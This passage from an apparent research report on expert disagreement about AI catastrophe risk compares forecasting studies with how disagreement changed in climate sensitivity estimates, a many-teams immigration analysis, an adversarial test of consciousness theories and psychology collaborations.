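| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Yes | Yes | Gap between medians fell 20% in points and 8% in log-odds |

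Only the adversarial collaboration meets most of the conditions, but it was small and brief, and it ended before most of the advances in this period.

LEAP could fill much of the gap by repeating its catastrophe question before 2028 and publishing the individual answers. It would need to keep the same members, since those who leave may hold different views from those who stay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that following the same people may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise. To measure the noise directly, LEAP could ask some members the same question twice within a few weeks, when little about AI had changed. If their answers varied as much over those weeks as over a year, the yearly changes would reveal little about the effect of better measurement.

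## Whether better measurement narrowed expert disagreement in other sciences

Repeated studies of AI risk go back only a few years, too short a time to show whether experts eventually agree. Scientists in other fields have disagreed for much longer while their measurements improved. One of the longest disagreements is over the value of a single number in climate science.

### Four decades of estimating climate sensitivity

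Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* quotes the panel's estimate, "near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has updated the estimate several times since.

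| Year | Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney panel | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | near 3 °C |
| 1990 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | none |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C |

The range was the same in 2013 as in 1979, although satellites, ocean instruments and faster computers had transformed the data. But scientists may have become more confident in that range. If Charney's panel used "probable error" in its strict statistical sense, its range had only an even chance of containing the true value. The IPCC describes its recent ranges as "likely", which means a probability of at least two in three.

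Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by only about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed, but feedbacks such as extra water vapour amplify the warming:

warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the combined strength of the feedbacks. A value of 0.5 gives 2.4 °C of warming, 0.6 gives 3 °C and 0.7 gives 4 °C. Knowing that *f* is within 0.1 of 0.6 therefore still leaves a wide range of possible warming, which extends further above 3 °C than below it.

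In 2021 the IPCC halved the width of its likely range for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* attributes the narrower range to better knowledge of climate processes, of ancient climates and of how the climate responds when it traps more heat. Estimates from the newest climate models ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, a wider spread than in the previous generation, and the IPCC did not use them directly as a line of evidence.

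In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Steven Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine studies of individual feedbacks, the warming recorded since the industrial era began, and traces of ancient climates. A sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C.

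Averaging several estimates reduces the error more when their errors are independent. Suppose three estimates each give 3 °C, with an error of 1.5 °C either way. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the error by √3, to about 0.9 °C. If the methods share some assumption, so that each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to about 1.2 °C.

Scientists still had to use judgement after combining the evidence. According to the same assessment, no line of evidence is conclusive alone, each rests on assumptions nobody can prove, and individual scientists generally understand only one or a few lines of evidence fully.

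### When learning makes experts less certain

The IPCC's range is a collective judgement, and individual scientists may disagree more than it suggests. In a 1995 study, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists and found more disagreement than consensus reports usually conveyed, although less so on climate sensitivity itself. They concluded that research was unlikely to reduce the overall uncertainty greatly in the following few decades.

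For a 2010 study, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists. Under one moderate warming scenario, their median forecasts of the temperature rise between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. Ten of them gave a probability of more than 17% that climate sensitivity exceeded 4.5 °C. Most expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. The IPCC halved its range for climate sensitivity 11 years later, so the scientists may have been too pessimistic. But only interviewing them again could show how much their own views had narrowed.

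New evidence can also widen a range of estimates. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity after studies of longer temperature records pointed to lower values. It gave no best estimate that year because different lines of evidence supported different values.

New evidence can make a careful reasoner less certain. Suppose a scientist gives a 90% probability to a theory that implies 3 °C of warming and 10% to a theory that implies 6 °C. A new result is nine times as likely under the second theory, so the scientist now considers the two equally likely, and the standard deviation of their estimate rises from 0.9 to 1.5 °C. A coherent person must expect evidence to reduce their uncertainty on average, but any single result may increase it. A few years of growing uncertainty about AI would therefore not show that the measurements were useless.

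### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Climate scientists worked with different kinds of evidence, but researchers who share a single dataset can also reach very different conclusions, as Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received the same survey data, covering 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

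The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were not statistically distinguishable from zero, about a quarter indicated that immigration reduces support, and 17% indicated that it increases support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

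Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 choices and other features that at least three teams had in common, and measured the researchers' expertise and earlier beliefs. Together, these factors left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. The teams could revise their work after seeing everyone else's results, but the only ones that did were correcting mistakes in their code.

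Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They could use two measures of immigration and six survey questions, on subjects from jobs to housing, and immigration might affect support for one policy but not another. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke said that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem to suit it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell's point is fair, but it probably explains little of the spread. The original analysis considered which survey question and measure each estimate used, and all the design choices it identified explained only 2.6% of the variation.

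Researchers now disagree about whether the teams' attitudes to immigration were linked to their results. The 2022 study found no link, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to five research design choices. The two groups' raw averages differed by only 0.033, but the gap grew to 0.085 after adjustments, mainly for the researchers' academic disciplines.

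Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) replied in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the result depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. Correcting it made the link statistically insignificant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied that there was an error and stood by their conclusions. The effect is weak evidence of bias because it depends so much on adjustments and on four teams.

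Analysts may have disagreed unusually widely in the immigration study. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave almost the same numerical result as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups tested seven hypotheses on one dataset of brain scans, and at least 80% of the groups gave the same answer on five of them.

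A benchmark score leaves less room for interpretation than a large survey, but turning it into a risk estimate takes many judgements. If small, unrecorded judgements also shape estimates of AI risk, they could help explain why no single question in the 2023 adversarial collaboration accounted for more than about a tenth of the disagreement.

### Two theories of consciousness

Unlike the immigration teams, two groups of neuroscientists each had a well-known theory of their own to defend when they agreed to a joint test. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

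Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central.

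Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to write down the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and what each outcome would mean. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 participants, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and with electrodes inside the brain in 34 people with epilepsy.

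| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about an image | At the back: found | In the prefrontal cortex: found for the type of image, mostly not for its orientation |
| What happens while the image is visible | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image: found for the type of image, not for its orientation | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears: only the first found |
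| How brain areas synchronise | Lasting synchrony at the back: not found | Brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex: not found on the agreed measure, found on an exploratory one |

The missing second burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same method detected it at ten electrodes elsewhere. Integrated information theory's biggest problem was the missing synchrony, but that failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the visual areas where the synchrony should have appeared.

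Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of each theory added their own interpretations, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the workspace theorists have also published a reading of the data. Relations in the wider field got worse, and in September 2023, after the first results had become public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

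The test examined where in the brain each theory places consciousness, because each theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test. Either theory could therefore survive a failed prediction. As Ferrante and colleagues point out, a theorist can change the location and keep the core.

Better measurement made the questions about consciousness more precise. Global workspace theorists now have to say whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences or only abstract features, such as whether an image is a face. Supporters of both theories co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests in monkeys and mice.

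### Agreement on the data in psychology

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. Researchers from all three camps worked together on *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the researchers' work was choosing a measure. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, and the only one nobody objected to was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then asked 6,181 Americans to rate the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of them, and rate them again. One pair of statements was that the economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

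Conservatives changed their ratings slightly less than liberals, by about 18 points compared with 20 in the first study and 13 compared with 15 in the second. People with more extreme views also moved a little less than moderates. These differences were all very small.

The three camps agreed on the size and direction of these effects but not on what they meant. Bowes and colleagues accept that some scholars will see good support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, and others for the view that the two sides are equally rigid. They had deliberately not settled in advance how large an effect would have to be to count. They concluded that they might need to change their own beliefs, and that it would be more useful to ask when political views make people rigid than who is more rigid.

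Another dispute ended in clearer agreement. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate more when the group is also a minority where they live. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the joint test in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Language models organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined into two. The experiments found both the general overestimation and the further increase for local minorities, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison collaboration without AI, so it doesn't show whether the convergence depended on the language models.

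### What the successful cases had that AI risk lacks

The question about faces and the estimate of climate sensitivity suggest some conditions that help experts agree. But the two cases differ in many ways, and two successes can't prove what produces agreement.

Psychologists and climate scientists can observe outcomes repeatedly. Psychologists can rerun an experiment on faces with new participants, and every year adds to the temperature record. The Conversation reports that carbon dioxide rose by about 21% in the 40 years after Charney's panel met and the surface warmed by about 0.66 °C, roughly what a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C would produce. This is only a rough check, because the oceans delay warming and other pollutants also affect it. AI researchers get new capability scores every month, but nobody can observe a series of existential catastrophes. Smaller incidents recur, but experts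 disagree about whether they come from the same process as a catastrophe would.

Better measurement also helps narrow disagreement when experts agree on the mechanism. Climate scientists who disagreed about sensitivity could still use the same formula for feedbacks, and all 14 experts Zickfeld interviewed named clouds as their largest source of uncertainty. They knew where a better measurement of clouds would enter the calculation. In AI, Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the basic structure of the causal model, so even if they accepted the same new result, they would have no shared calculation to put it into.

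Many AI benchmarks test overlapping skills in the same few models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Records of incidents, experiments on models' goals and the history of regulation are more independent. However, they would inform different steps on the way to harm, whereas the three lines of climate evidence all estimated one number, so good evidence about regulation cannot correct a mistake about models' goals. AI also has no accepted counterpart to the last ice age, a past event large enough to count strongly against one extreme of the estimates. The concerned group in the 2023 study used the extinction of other species in a similar way, but the sceptics preferred other comparisons.

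Finally, predictions should be testable soon. The consciousness study met this condition but did not settle the dispute, so early tests are not enough unless both sides have also agreed what they would give up if their predictions failed. Most participants in the 2023 study expected to learn little from the questions that would be resolved by 2030, so either side could get several of them wrong and keep its view of catastrophe.

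The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity did not narrow to half the width of the Charney panel's 1979 range until 2021, even though conditions were much better than they are for AI risk. If agreement about AI risk took as long, it would come decades after the three-year period in Christiano's warning.
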